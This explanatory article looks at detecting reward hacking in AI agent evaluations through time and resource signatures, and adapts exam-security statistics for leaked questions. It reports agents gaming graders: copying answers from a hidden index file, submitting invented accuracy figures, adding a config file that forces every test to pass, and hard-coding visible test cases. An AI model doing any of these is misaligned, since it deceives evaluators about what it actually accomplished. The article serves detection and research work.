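# Using time and resource signatures to detect reward hacking in agent evaluations

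## Reward hacking, leaked exam questions and the idea of checking the clock

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or reading and writing files, and using the results to choose its next step. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents on tasks that end with an automatic check. Some agents pass the check without doing the work, and one possible sign of this is that they used far too little time or computing resources.

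*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent gets a 50-megabyte log from a computer service, a time window and some error codes, and has to list the matching trace IDs (labels for individual requests). To do this honestly, the agent has to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the result to a file, which takes about eight tool calls (a tool call is one command or piece of code that the agent sends off to run). In one run, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, took two calls. It listed the contents of the task folder, found an index file that the grading software used but the instructions never mentioned, and copied the finished IDs. They were correct, so the run passed. When Thaman removed the index, the same agent solved the task honestly.

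The file that o3 handed in would have looked the same either way. The number of tool calls would not.

### What an agent evaluation consists of

Agent evaluations have much the same parts everywhere, though papers use different names for them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes these parts. A task is a single test with set inputs and a condition for success. The agent works on it inside an environment, usually a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) that holds the files it needs. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back their results and decides when it stops. The grader is the program or model that decides whether the attempt passed. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, with its full log of actions (Anthropic's word is "trial", and others write "trajectory" or "rollout"). Because a model's output varies between attempts,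 evaluators usually collect several runs per task.

Thaman's benchmark uses a very simple scaffold. It gives the model a short instruction, a file describing the task, and access to a command shell, a Python interpreter and files. The model sends a tool call, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model signals that it is finished or 15 minutes pass. A grader outside the sandbox then recomputes the correct answer and compares it with the model's. In coding evaluations, the grader is typically a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the agent a bug report from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix.

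Graders of this kind check the end state, but the log also includes routine records of the run. Anthropic's sample set-up for a coding task records the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and the time until the last token arrives. These figures make up a run's resource signature, the pattern of time, tokens, tool calls or money it used. Most evaluators already have these numbers, even if they don't look at them.

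### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the task, its environment or its grader instead of doing the task as intended. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A shortcut is the particular exploit that a hacking run uses.

In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, took the position that the evaluator's intention decides what counts as cheating. On this view, a run can count as cheating even if it broke no written rule and the model had no way of knowing that the route was off limits, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it measures. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls any pass that does not reflect the intended ability "unearned". It reserves "violation"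 for unearned passes where the log shows a concrete bypass, a knowing choice to use it and a link to the grade. The broader category suits a check based on time or cost better, because these measurements don't show what the model knew it was doing.

An unexpected solution is not always a hack, though. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

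The log-search run is an example of using leaked answers, the most common type of shortcut in recent audits. The answer is often in a software project's version history, which may contain the fix that the task asks for. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the official patches from that history. Models can also find answers online. According to NIST, the company Scale AI caught models doing this, and their performance fell by about 15% once it blocked one site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

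An agent can also alter the test. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on SWE-bench with nine lines of code. The agent adds a configuration file that the testing program loads automatically, and the file changes the recorded outcome of every test to a pass without fixing the bug.

A third way to reward hack is to fabricate intermediate results, which is possible when a task has several stages and the grader checks only the last. One of Thaman's tasks asks the model to build a small machine-learning pipeline by preparing the data, choosing features, splitting the data, training and evaluating. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, noticed that it never opens the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, described this as "prioritizing producing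 a valid submission given time constraints". The automated checks accepted the submission, and only recomputing the results on hidden data revealed that the figures were invented.

In special-casing, the agent writes a solution that works only on the visible checks. Thaman illustrates this with a reconstructed trace rather than a real log. The task is to write a program that sorts documents into categories, and the agent writes a lookup table of the five file names in the visible tests. The program passes on all five but has zero accuracy on 200 other documents.

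How often reward hacking occurs depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, they confirmed violations on 24% of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and on 73% for its later Fable 5. The figure was 11% for the still newer Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warn that test conditions differed between models, so the figures do not rank the models cleanly. Even so, an evaluator who receives passing runs from a new model cannot assume in advance that hacks are either rare or common.

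The score also can't settle whether an agent hacked its reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tests how well language models can spot hacks in logs of automated research, explains that reward hacking is a property of how the reward came about, so a judge has to look at the run. Luo and colleagues use one language model to read each log, a second to challenge the verdict, and another to arbitrate when the two disagree. This takes a lot of reading, so it would be useful to have a number, already in the log, that an evaluator could use to decide where to read first.

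### The same problem in an exam hall

Exam security researchers have studied a similar problem called item preknowledge, in which a test taker knows a question (an "item") or its answer before the test. Somebody memorises or steals questions and passes them on, and later candidates answer them from memory without visibly cheating. Questions believed to have leaked are called compromised items, and the rest are called secure. Lee and Wollack (2020), in *Concurrent Use of Response Time and Response Accuracy for Detecting Examinees with Item Preknowledge*, point out that identity checks and proctors work well enough against copying and smuggled notes but are ineffective against preknowledge.

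However, computer-based exams record how long each answer took. Someone who already knows the answer does not need to work it out, so they answer too quickly for the question. *Testing for Aberrant Behavior in Response Time Modeling* gives the standard example, a quick correct answer to a difficult question. Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) looked for that combination in two real licensing exams in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*. In one exam, they found two possibly exposed questions out of 111 and two candidates out of 1,172 with some signs of preknowledge on several questions, but they found nothing in the other.

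The pattern requires answers to be correct as well as fast because candidates who are bored or running out of time also answer very fast, by guessing. Wise and Kuhfeld (2020), who study such rapid guesses, note that accuracy should separate the two groups, since guesses are mostly wrong and answers from preknowledge are mostly right. The same filter takes no extra work to apply to agents. An agent that gives up after two tool calls also uses few resources, but it fails, so a check limited to passing runs excludes it.

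The comparison with leaked exam questions is inexact in places. The o3 run did not start with the trace IDs and had to spend effort finding them during the task. A model whose training data included the benchmark's answers is a closer match to a candidate with preknowledge. The nine-line file also does roughly the equivalent of rewriting the marking scheme, which a candidate in a test centre cannot do.

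### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to agents, the exam inference needs three premises:

1. Shortcuts save resources. A run that hacks a task uses less time, fewer tokens or fewer tool calls than an honest success at the same task.
2. Honest cost is predictable. An evaluator can estimate, within some margin, what an honest success by this agent on this task would use.
3. Few honest runs are equally cheap.

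If these premises hold, a pass that uses far less time or other resources than predicted is more likely than an ordinary pass to be a hack. Each premise could be false, and later sections test them one at a time.

Exam researchers have mostly treated it as obvious that candidates who have seen the questions beforehand answer faster. Lee and Wollack call the shorter response time "a commonly held belief" and add that no detailed studies show how these candidates behave. On the AI side, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high reward is "computationally cheaper" to get there. That is part of a hypothesis about training, and it doesn't predict how much time or compute a single run will use. An agent might search a project's history for an hour before it finds the patch to copy.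 A check for unusually fast runs would also miss another of Thaman's reconstructed traces, in which an agent writes code that keeps retrying a database connection for more than 300 seconds, so that the run hits a 120-second limit and is recorded as "incomplete" instead of getting a low score.

A short response time means little without a prediction of how long the person should take, which depends on what the question demands and how fast the person generally works. In *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Guo treat separating these two factors as necessary for detecting any aberrant pattern, and they use a lognormal model of response times to do it. Thaman's eight calls are a rough figure for one task, and a model that works differently might need five or fifteen without cheating.

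The third premise looks weakest for strong agents. Wise and Kuhfeld mention that a time threshold would misjudge test takers who know a fact so well that they answer correctly at once. Similarly, in the log search, a capable model could put the parsing, filtering, de-duplication and writing into one Python script and finish in two or three calls without ever opening the index file.

At least one developer still uses a signal of this kind. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026), a report on a model for office work, describes how the team screened its training runs with automatic detectors and also looked for "anomalously high reward with little work" compared with other runs. The team further reviewed every run in the context of its task. It confirmed a hack only where it could tie a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, so high reward for little work was not enough by itself. It confirmed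 hacks in four of 4,352 runs, all on the same task.

### Counting the errors

Any such check makes two kinds of mistake, and the usual measures keep them apart. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of dishonest runs or test takers that a check catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose a check goes through 1,000 passing runs, with invented numbers:

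| | Hacked runs | Honest runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The check flags 80 of the 100 hacked runs, a TPR of 80%, and 45 of the 900 honest runs, an FPR of 5%. Yet 45 of the 125 flagged runs (36%) are honest, because honest runs outnumber hacked ones nine to one. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs were hacked and both rates stayed the same, the check would flag 16 hacked runs and 49 honest ones, so about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

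The denominators are easy to mix up. Thaman inspected 50 runs that the benchmark's own monitor had flagged, judged three of the flags mistaken, and reports a false-positive rate of 6%. That is the share of flags that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 36% in the example, not the 5%. Papers on exams often use "sensitivity" for the TPR and "specificity" for one minus the FPR. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) reports a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.95 for a simulated check on leaked questions, which means a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 5%.

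Both rates depend on the threshold below which the evaluator treats time or resource use as suspicious. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the need to choose a threshold by measuring the probability that a detector scores a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two hacked runs made 2 and 6 tool calls, three honest runs made 5, 8 and 9, and the detector scores runs with fewer calls as more suspicious. There are six possible pairs of a hacked and an honest run, and the hacked run looks more suspicious in all of them except the pair with 6 and 5 calls. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

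All three measures depend on someone knowing which runs were hacked. Two of Luo's co-authors independently labelled 39 passing runs as earned or unearned using the full logs, and they disagreed on five.

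## The lognormal model of response times

Van der Linden and Guo separate a question's demands from a person's speed using the lognormal model from van der Linden's *A Lognormal Model for Response Times on Test Items* (2006). It is one of the most popular models of response times.

### Time intensity, speed and discrimination

*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) derives the model from the everyday definition of speed. A car's average speed is distance divided by time. On a test item, the work the item requires takes the place of distance, so speed is work divided by time, and time is work divided by speed. Suppose one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, while another adds 58, 79, 375 and 229 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but may have worked faster, because the second sum has more steps.

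Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. For person i and item j, the model is:

ln Tᵢⱼ = βⱼ − τᵢ + εᵢⱼ

T is the response time and ln is the natural logarithm. The time intensity β measures how much time the item typically takes, and τ is the person's speed. The last term, ε, is random variation, since the same person would not take exactly the same time twice. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/α, where α is the item's discrimination. The log of the response time is therefore normally distributed with mean β − τ, and a variable whose log is normally distributed is called lognormal.

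An item's time intensity is different from its difficulty. Anyone who can add three-digit numbers will probably get both a short sum and a long one right, but the long one takes more time. Differences in time intensity can dominate raw times. Van der Linden arbitrarily picked two students from a large data set and compared their times on the first 15 items of a college test. The times correlated at 0.89 because some items took both students longer.

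Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, a difference in speed multiplies response times by a constant factor. A person with τ = 0.3 needs e^−0.3, or about 74%, of the time that a person with τ = 0 needs, whether the item takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

Discrimination, α, describes how tightly the times on an item cluster. With α = 2, a person's log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of their times on such items fall within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time. When α is high, times vary little for reasons other than speed, so a single time is more informative about how fast the person works. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes a free program by Fox, Klotzke and Klein Entink in which "time discrimination" instead multiplies speed, so that working faster saves proportionally more time on some items than on others. A separate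 parameter sets the spread of the times.

Taking logarithms also makes the distribution of response times more symmetric, so a normal curve describes it reasonably well. On the original scale, a few slow answers usually stretch the distribution to the right, because response times cannot go below zero but have no upper limit.

Only the difference β − τ affects the predicted time, so adding 1 to every time intensity and every speed would leave all predictions unchanged. Van der Linden fixes the parameter values by setting the average speed in the population to zero. A person with τ = 0 then works at average speed, and e^β is that person's typical time. Speed is therefore relative, and the same person would have a higher τ in a slower group. Switching the unit of time from seconds to minutes subtracts ln 60 from every β and changes nothing else.

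### From a response time to a standardized residual

If a respondent of average speed typically finishes a task in 600 seconds, then β = ln 600, or about 6.40. For a somewhat fast respondent with τ = 0.3, the expected log time is 6.40 − 0.30 = 6.10, which corresponds to a median time of about 445 seconds. If α = 2, about 95% of this respondent's honest times on such a task would lie between 167 and 1,184 seconds.

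Now suppose the respondent finishes in 120 seconds. The log of 120 is about 4.79. The standardized residual is the observed log time minus the expected one, divided by the standard deviation, and dividing by 1/α is the same as multiplying by α:

2 × (4.79 − 6.10) ≈ −2.6

A normal variable is this low or lower about 0.4% of the time. If the model and its parameters are right, flagging every residual at or below this value would therefore give a false positive rate of about four in every 1,000 honest respondents. This rate is not the probability that a flagged respondent was honest.

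The result is sensitive to the parameters. Here is the same time of 120 seconds under different values:

| Parameters | Typical time | Standardized residual | Honest respondents this fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, τ = 0.3 | 445 s | −2.6 | 0.4% |
| α = 2, τ = 0 | 600 s | −3.2 | 0.06% |
| α = 2, τ = 0.8 | 270 s | −1.6 | 5% |
| α = 1, τ = 0.3 | 445 s | −1.3 | 10% |

Two minutes would be unremarkable for a very fast respondent or on a task where times vary a lot. Exam researchers have used residuals like these to build several tests for cheating, all of which depend on good estimates of speed and discrimination.

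### How well the model fits

Van der Linden first tried the model on response times from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which the US military uses to select recruits. The test was adaptive, so the computer chose each question based on the answers so far. To check the fit, van der Linden calculated the probability under the model of a more extreme time than each one observed. If a model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a fifth below 0.2 and so on.

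The lognormal model had an excellent fit. A normal model did not, because it could not reproduce the skew of the response times. Giving every item the same discrimination made the fit only slightly worse, which is useful when there is too little data to estimate a separate α for each item. Van der Linden's *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2005) shows the best-fitting and worst-fitting of the 48 items, each with 2,000 test takers, and describes even the worst fit as satisfactory.

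For catching shortcuts, however, the model's fit at the fast end matters more than its overall fit. In later applications, van der Linden found that very fast answers to some items were slightly rarer than the model predicted. This error makes a check more conservative than it appears, because fewer than the nominal 0.4% of honest respondents would fall below the threshold.

One possible reason is that the lognormal distribution allows times arbitrarily close to zero, whereas reading and answering a question takes some minimum time. Ranger, Kuhn and Ortner (2020), in *Modeling Responses and Response Times in Tests With the Hierarchical Model*, used a shifted lognormal model, which takes the logarithm of the time above a minimum. This improved the fit in both of the data sets they analysed. The change can have a large effect on the residuals of extreme times. Suppose the task in the example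 needs at least 60 seconds, with the median still at 445 seconds and α still at 2. The residual for 120 seconds would then be 2 × (ln 60 − ln 385), or about −3.7, and only about one honest respondent in 10,000 would be that fast. Refitting the model would also change α, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice.

If the lognormal model is right, log times should be normally distributed, and a single underlying factor, speed, should explain why a person's times on different items are correlated. Sinharay and van Rijn (2020), in *Assessing Fit of the Lognormal Model for Response Times*, adapted several existing tests of these properties and found that the two most powerful were the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of normality, and a test from factor analysis.

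Some data depart from the model. *Generalized Latent Variable Models for Location, Scale, and Shape parameters* analyses items from the 2018 round of PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The spread of log times changed with the test taker's speed on five of the items, and the skewness changed with it on seven. A single α per item cannot describe these changes. The same residual of −2.6 could then be a one-in-200 event for test takers at one speed and considerably more common for those at another.

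The lognormal model also only describes times. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) reports that the model became popular because it is practical and often fits very well, and that its users make no claims about the mental process behind an answer. Some rival distributions can be derived from a process. For example, a gamma distribution arises when a person completes several steps in sequence and each takes an exponentially distributed time. But De Boeck and Jeon report that even the psychologist Duncan Luce, who set out to infer processes from the shapes of such distributions, found the connection less clear than one would like. A residual of −2.6 therefore shows that a time was unusual under the model, but not what the respondent did to produce it.

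### Joining speed to ability

The model described so far does not account for whether the answers were correct. Van der Linden's two-level hierarchical model, published as a research report in 2005 and as a journal article in 2007, adds this information.

The lower level consists of two separate models for each person and item. The first is the lognormal model for time. The second comes from item response theory, the standard framework for estimating ability from test answers, and gives the probability of a correct answer:

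P(correct) = c + (1 − c) Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's response discrimination, a, controls how sharply the probability rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The two models have no parameters in common.

The upper level connects them. It describes how speed and ability vary together across people, using a normal distribution for the pair with a correlation that the data determine. A similar distribution covers the items and lets difficult items have higher or lower time intensities. Van der Linden's 2009 paper collects estimates of these correlations from several tests:

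| Test | Speed and ability | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Armed-services arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| US accountancy licensing exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GMAT, quantitative section | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 | not estimated |

Harder items usually take longer, except on the GMAT. Abler people tend to work faster on some tests and slower on others. Van der Linden's explanation is that they manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best respondents will be the fastest or the slowest without data from the test in question.

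Some earlier models built a speed–accuracy trade-off into the formula for a correct answer. Edward Roskam's 1987 model adds the log of the time spent on an item to the person's ability, so anyone who spends long enough on an item will almost certainly get it right. Van der Linden objects that this confuses differences within a person with differences between people. Each person becomes less accurate when hurrying, but that doesn't determine whether fast people are more or less accurate than slow people. As long as each person keeps to one speed during a test, the model needs only one speed and one ability per person. Speed and ability can be positively correlated across people even though everyone would make more mistakes by rushing.

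The separation also explains otherwise misleading patterns. On the armed-services arithmetic test, ability and speed were practically unrelated, but people with higher ability spent more time on the test because the adaptive algorithm gave them harder questions, which took longer. Someone who looked only at total times might have concluded that able people work slowly.

Joint modelling also makes estimates of speed and ability more precise when the two are correlated, because a person's answers then give some information about their speed, and their response times give some about their ability. The *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) applies the same structure to language models, replacing response time with the length of the model's chain of thought.

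### Constant speed and independence

The hierarchical model makes two main assumptions. The first is that each person works at a constant speed throughout the test, after allowing for the time intensities of the items. The second is that, given a person's speed and ability, results on different items are independent, as are response times on different items, and the result on each item is independent of the time spent on it.

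Van der Linden and colleagues tested both assumptions on the accountancy exam, where candidates saw the items in random order, so they could separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content. Candidates were a little slow at the beginning, but the largest average delay was 1.3 seconds, compared with an average of nearly a minute per item. Violations of independence were small, though statistically significant, as almost any deviation is with so many candidates. The average dependence between correctness and time on the same item was a shift of 0.47 seconds, and the average correlation between residual times on pairs of items was 0.06.

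The model does not suit every test. Van der Linden mentions reading tests in which several questions share a passage. Some people read the whole passage first and others go back and forth between passage and questions, and the model cannot represent these two strategies. A tight time limit also causes problems, because people speed up as it approaches. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* therefore considers the framework adequate for tests with generous limits or none, and applies it to 445 people taking an 11-item simulation without a limit.

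The more recent *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* (Huang, 2026) cites a series of studies that found violations of independence in practice. On items that mostly require memory, people who retrieve the answer automatically are both faster and more often correct than their general speed and ability would predict. On other items, slower responses are more often correct, because people who take more care need longer and make fewer mistakes. In Huang's simulations, the standard hierarchical model gave biased estimates when such dependencies were present. Huang's alternative model allows a person to switch between a faster and a slower mode from one item to the next, and each item has a separate time intensity for each mode. It fitted data from a large-scale assessment better than the standard model, which distorted the relationship between speed and ability.

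A violation of constant speed can be a sign of preknowledge. A candidate who has seen ten of the questions in advance will be unusually fast on those ten and work at a normal pace on the rest. Van der Linden recommends assuming constant speed first and then looking for departures from it, since without this baseline a change in behaviour might go unnoticed. But honest behaviour, such as recalling a well-known fact, can also cause departures.

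Researchers can relax the assumption of constant speed. The LNIRT program can fit a speed that changes gradually over the test, and *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) uses change-points that differ from person to person. But a model flexible enough to fit a sudden burst of speed as part of a person's normal pattern will leave small residuals during that burst, so a check based on residuals may miss it.

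### Estimating the parameters

In a real application, nobody knows β, α or τ beforehand. With 2,000 test takers and 48 items, the time model alone has 2,000 speeds, 48 time intensities and 48 discriminations to estimate. Van der Linden uses Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution for each parameter and updates it with the data. The resulting joint distribution, called the posterior, has far too many dimensions to calculate directly. A Gibbs sampler gets around this by drawing random values for one group of parameters at a time while holding the others at their latest values. For the time model, one round goes as follows:

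1. Draw each person's speed. Every item provides an estimate of it, β − ln t, where t is the person's time on that item. The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on a weighted average of these estimates and the mean speed expected for that person. Each item has a weight of α².
2. Draw each item's time intensity in the same way, using ln t + τ from every person who answered the item.
3. Draw each item's discrimination. This distribution has no convenient formula, so the sampler proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it according to how well it explains the times compared with the old one.
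4. Draw the means, variances and correlations of the upper level, given the latest values for people and items.

The sampler repeats this many times. After an initial period, the draws approximate the posterior, so their average is an estimate and their spread measures its uncertainty. The full hierarchical model also needs steps for ability, difficulty and guessing, and van der Linden's version has ten steps in total.

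The uncertainty affects how surprising a fast time is. The worked example took τ = 0.3 as given, but suppose the evaluator has to estimate it from three other tasks, each with α = 2, on which the respondent's log times averaged 0.4 below the time intensities. Suppose also that speeds in the population have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The three tasks have a combined weight of 3 × 2² = 12, and the population mean has a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. The estimated speed is (12 × 0.4 + 4 × 0)/16 = 0.3, as before, but now with a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25.

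The predicted log time for the new task then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.25²), or about 0.56 instead of 0.5. The residual for 120 seconds moves from −2.6 to −2.3, and the share of honest respondents who would be that fast rises from 0.4% to about 1%. A cut-off of 120 seconds therefore produces more than twice as many false alarms, even when β and α are known exactly.

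## How exam security finds preknowledge from response times

Candidates who have seen some questions in advance should answer them faster than the lognormal model predicts. Exam researchers have based several tests on this expectation. Some check one answer at a time, and others compare a candidate's speed on compromised questions with their speed on secure ones.

A hypothetical candidate makes the tests easier to compare. The exam has 25 items with known time intensities, each with discrimination α = 2. Five items have leaked, and the candidate answers those in 55% of the time they would need without the leak. This is a speed difference of 0.6 on the log scale, because e^−0.6 is about 0.55.

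### Outlying times on single items

The simplest test calculates the standardized residual for every answer and flags answers whose residual falls below a cut-off. Van der Linden and van Krimpen-Stoop evaluated this approach in *Using Response Times to Detect Aberrant Responses in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2003).

This low detection rate is unsurprising because single response times vary so much. Knowing an answer lowers the invented candidate's log time by 0.6, which is 1.2 standard deviations. A cut-off of −1.64 wrongly flags 5% of honest answers and catches only about 33% of this candidate's answers to leaked items. Over 25 items, about 72% of honest candidates would have at least one answer flagged.

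The 2003 paper also tried a Bayesian version, which caught more aberrant times but raised more false alarms. Van der Linden and Guo developed the Bayesian approach further. Their check of a single answer has three steps:

1. Set aside the time on the item in question and estimate the candidate's speed from the other items.
2. Predict the log time on the item, allowing for the uncertainty about the candidate's speed.
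3. Compare the actual time with this prediction, and flag it if so fast a time would be very improbable.

This is why the respondent who took 120 seconds, and had data from only three other tasks, has a residual of −2.3 instead of −2.6.

In a second version of the check, van der Linden and Guo also use the respondent's answers to estimate speed. Suppose speed and ability have a correlation of −0.25, as on the quantitative section of the GMAT, and the same respondent is one standard deviation above average in ability. Before using any response times, the model then predicts a speed of about −0.13 instead of 0. Because the correlation is weak, the answers change the result very little. After the three other tasks, the estimated speed is 0.26 instead of 0.30, and the residual is −2.4 instead of −2.3.

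Both versions are less reliable for candidates who have seen much of the exam, because fast answers to leaked items raise the estimate of the candidate's normal speed. If half of the items are familiar, the estimate includes about half of the speed-up. A speed-up of 0.6 on the log scale then looks like only 0.3, and answers to the other items look 0.3 too slow.

Investigators can also test a candidate's times as a whole, which avoids flagging people for one odd answer. *Testing for Aberrant Behavior in Response Time Modeling* proposes significance tests of this kind. A simple version squares the residuals and adds them up. For an honest candidate on a 25-item exam, the sum averages 24 and exceeds 36.4 about 5% of the time. The average is 24 rather than 25 because the candidate's speed is estimated from the same times. For the invented candidate, the sum averages about 30, so a cut-off of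 36.4 would catch only about one such candidate in five. The sum treats slow answers like fast ones and gives the 20 secure items as much weight as the five leaked ones.

A candidate who recalls some answers and works out others should also have more widely scattered residuals than someone who works at one pace. *Expanding the Lognormal Response Time model to detect anomalous testing behavior* (Hurtz, 2024) describes research at the testing company PSI that uses the spread and shape of a person's residuals as a sign of cheating. This method doesn't need a list of leaked items, but it can't distinguish preknowledge from other reasons for an uneven pace.

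### Comparing speed on compromised and secure items

Exam boards sometimes know which items have leaked, for example after finding them on a website. Sinharay's *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Response Times* (2020) introduced a statistic for this case that measures how much faster a candidate works on the compromised items than on the secure ones. Candidates who are fast on both sets don't stand out.

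With known item parameters, the calculation is short:

1. For each item, calculate β − ln t, which is an estimate of the candidate's speed.
2. Average these estimates over the compromised items and, separately, over the secure items, giving each item a weight of α².
3. Subtract the secure average from the compromised average.
4. Divide by the standard error, √(1/W_C + 1/W_S), where W_C and W_S are the total weights of the compromised and secure items.

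Suppose the invented candidate's log times average 0.7 below the time intensities on the five compromised items and 0.1 below them on the twenty secure items. The estimated speeds are 0.7 and 0.1, so the difference is 0.6. The compromised items have a total weight of 5 × 2² = 20 and the secure items 20 × 2² = 80. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/80) = √0.0625 = 0.25, and therefore:

z = 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4

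If the model holds, an honest candidate gets a z of 2.4 or more about 0.8% of the time.

Sinharay derives the statistic from a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed times if the candidate has two speeds with their probability if the candidate has only one. Its signed square root is positive when the candidate is faster on the compromised items. With known item parameters and lognormal times, it equals the z above. Sinharay proved that the statistic follows a standard normal distribution when there is no preknowledge, so an exam board can look up the cut-off for any FPR in a normal table.

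How well the comparison works depends mostly on the number of compromised items. The table keeps the speed difference at 0.6, α at 2 and the length of the exam at 25 items:

| Compromised items | Secure items | Average z | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.2 | 32% | 13% |
| 2 | 23 | 1.6 | 49% | 24% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.4 | 77% | 53% |
| 10 | 15 | 2.9 | 90% | 73% |

With five leaked items, the comparison catches 77% of such candidates at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas the sum of squared residuals catches about 20%. Both tests use the same response times, but the comparison also uses information about which items were leaked. Adding secure items helps much less than adding leaked ones. Even with an unlimited number of secure items, the average z for five leaked items would only rise to 2.7.

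The list of leaked items has to be accurate, however. If two of the five items on it had not leaked, the invented candidate would be fast on only three, and the average z would drop from 2.4 to 1.4. Leaked items that the exam board mistakes for secure ones also lower the average z, because they raise the baseline. If the candidate had seen five of the twenty "secure" items as well, the average z would be 1.8. *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data* (Toton and Maynes, 2019) describes simulations by Belov of a related method for scores, which still performed well when 15% of the supposedly secure items had leaked, but not when 30% had.

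*Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* (Xin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares Sinharay's test with two Bayesian alternatives. These are a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the times favour a difference in speed over no difference, and the posterior probability of a difference. In simulations, all three methods kept the FPR under control, and a speed difference of 0.35 to 0.50 was enough for accurate detection if candidates had seen at least 20% of the items beforehand (five items on a 25-item exam). The share of candidates with preknowledge had little effect when the item parameters were known.

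Preknowledge should also make an examinee more often correct on the compromised items, so accuracy can be compared in the same way as speed. *The Use of Item Scores and Response Times to Detect Examinees* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2019) combines both comparisons in one statistic, again for a known set of compromised items, and reports error rates close to the intended level. The combined statistic is most useful when neither the scores nor the times are conclusive alone.

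### The gated lognormal model

Sinharay's test assumes the time intensities are known. In practice, they have to be estimated, and if the sample includes cheaters, their fast answers make the leaked items look less time-consuming than they are. Honest candidates then look slow on those items, and the cheaters look less unusual.

Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023), in *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model to Identify Examinees*, deal with this by putting preknowledge into the response-time model itself. Each candidate has an ordinary speed and a second speed for familiar items. A "gate" determines which of them applies:

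- If the item is secure, or the candidate has no preknowledge, the expected log time is β minus the ordinary speed.
- If the item is compromised and the candidate has preknowledge, the expected log time is β minus the second speed.

The user states which items are compromised, and the model estimates everything else, including the probability that each candidate has preknowledge. Fast answers from candidates who probably have preknowledge then mostly affect their second speed and have less influence on β. A simpler remedy is to fit a model, remove the people it flags, estimate the item parameters again and repeat the statistical test. Toton and Maynes report that Eckerly and colleagues tried this in 2015 with a gated model for scores, and that it reduced false positives without losing detection power.

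Kasli and colleagues applied their model to two real data sets and to simulated data resembling them. They concluded that it can detect preknowledge under certain conditions, but that its performance is "highly dependent" on having the right list of compromised items. This is the same weakness as in Sinharay's comparison. The gate can protect the time intensities from cheats only on items that the user has labelled as compromised.

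The original gated model (Shu, Henson and Luecht, 2013) uses two abilities where Kasli and colleagues use two speeds. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* (Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied it to six 100-question exams at the University of Porto, counting questions reused from earlier exams as compromised. In simulations of similar exams where 5% of students cheated, the model flagged anyone whose estimated probability of cheating was above 90%. It caught 60% to 70% of the cheaters but also flagged about 22% of the honest students, which made 24% of students overall. On the real exams it flagged at most 3.4% of students. A 22% false positive rate would have produced far more flags than that even if nobody had cheated, so the simulated rate cannot be right for the real exams unless their analysis used a much stricter cut-off.

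### An experiment with known preknowledge

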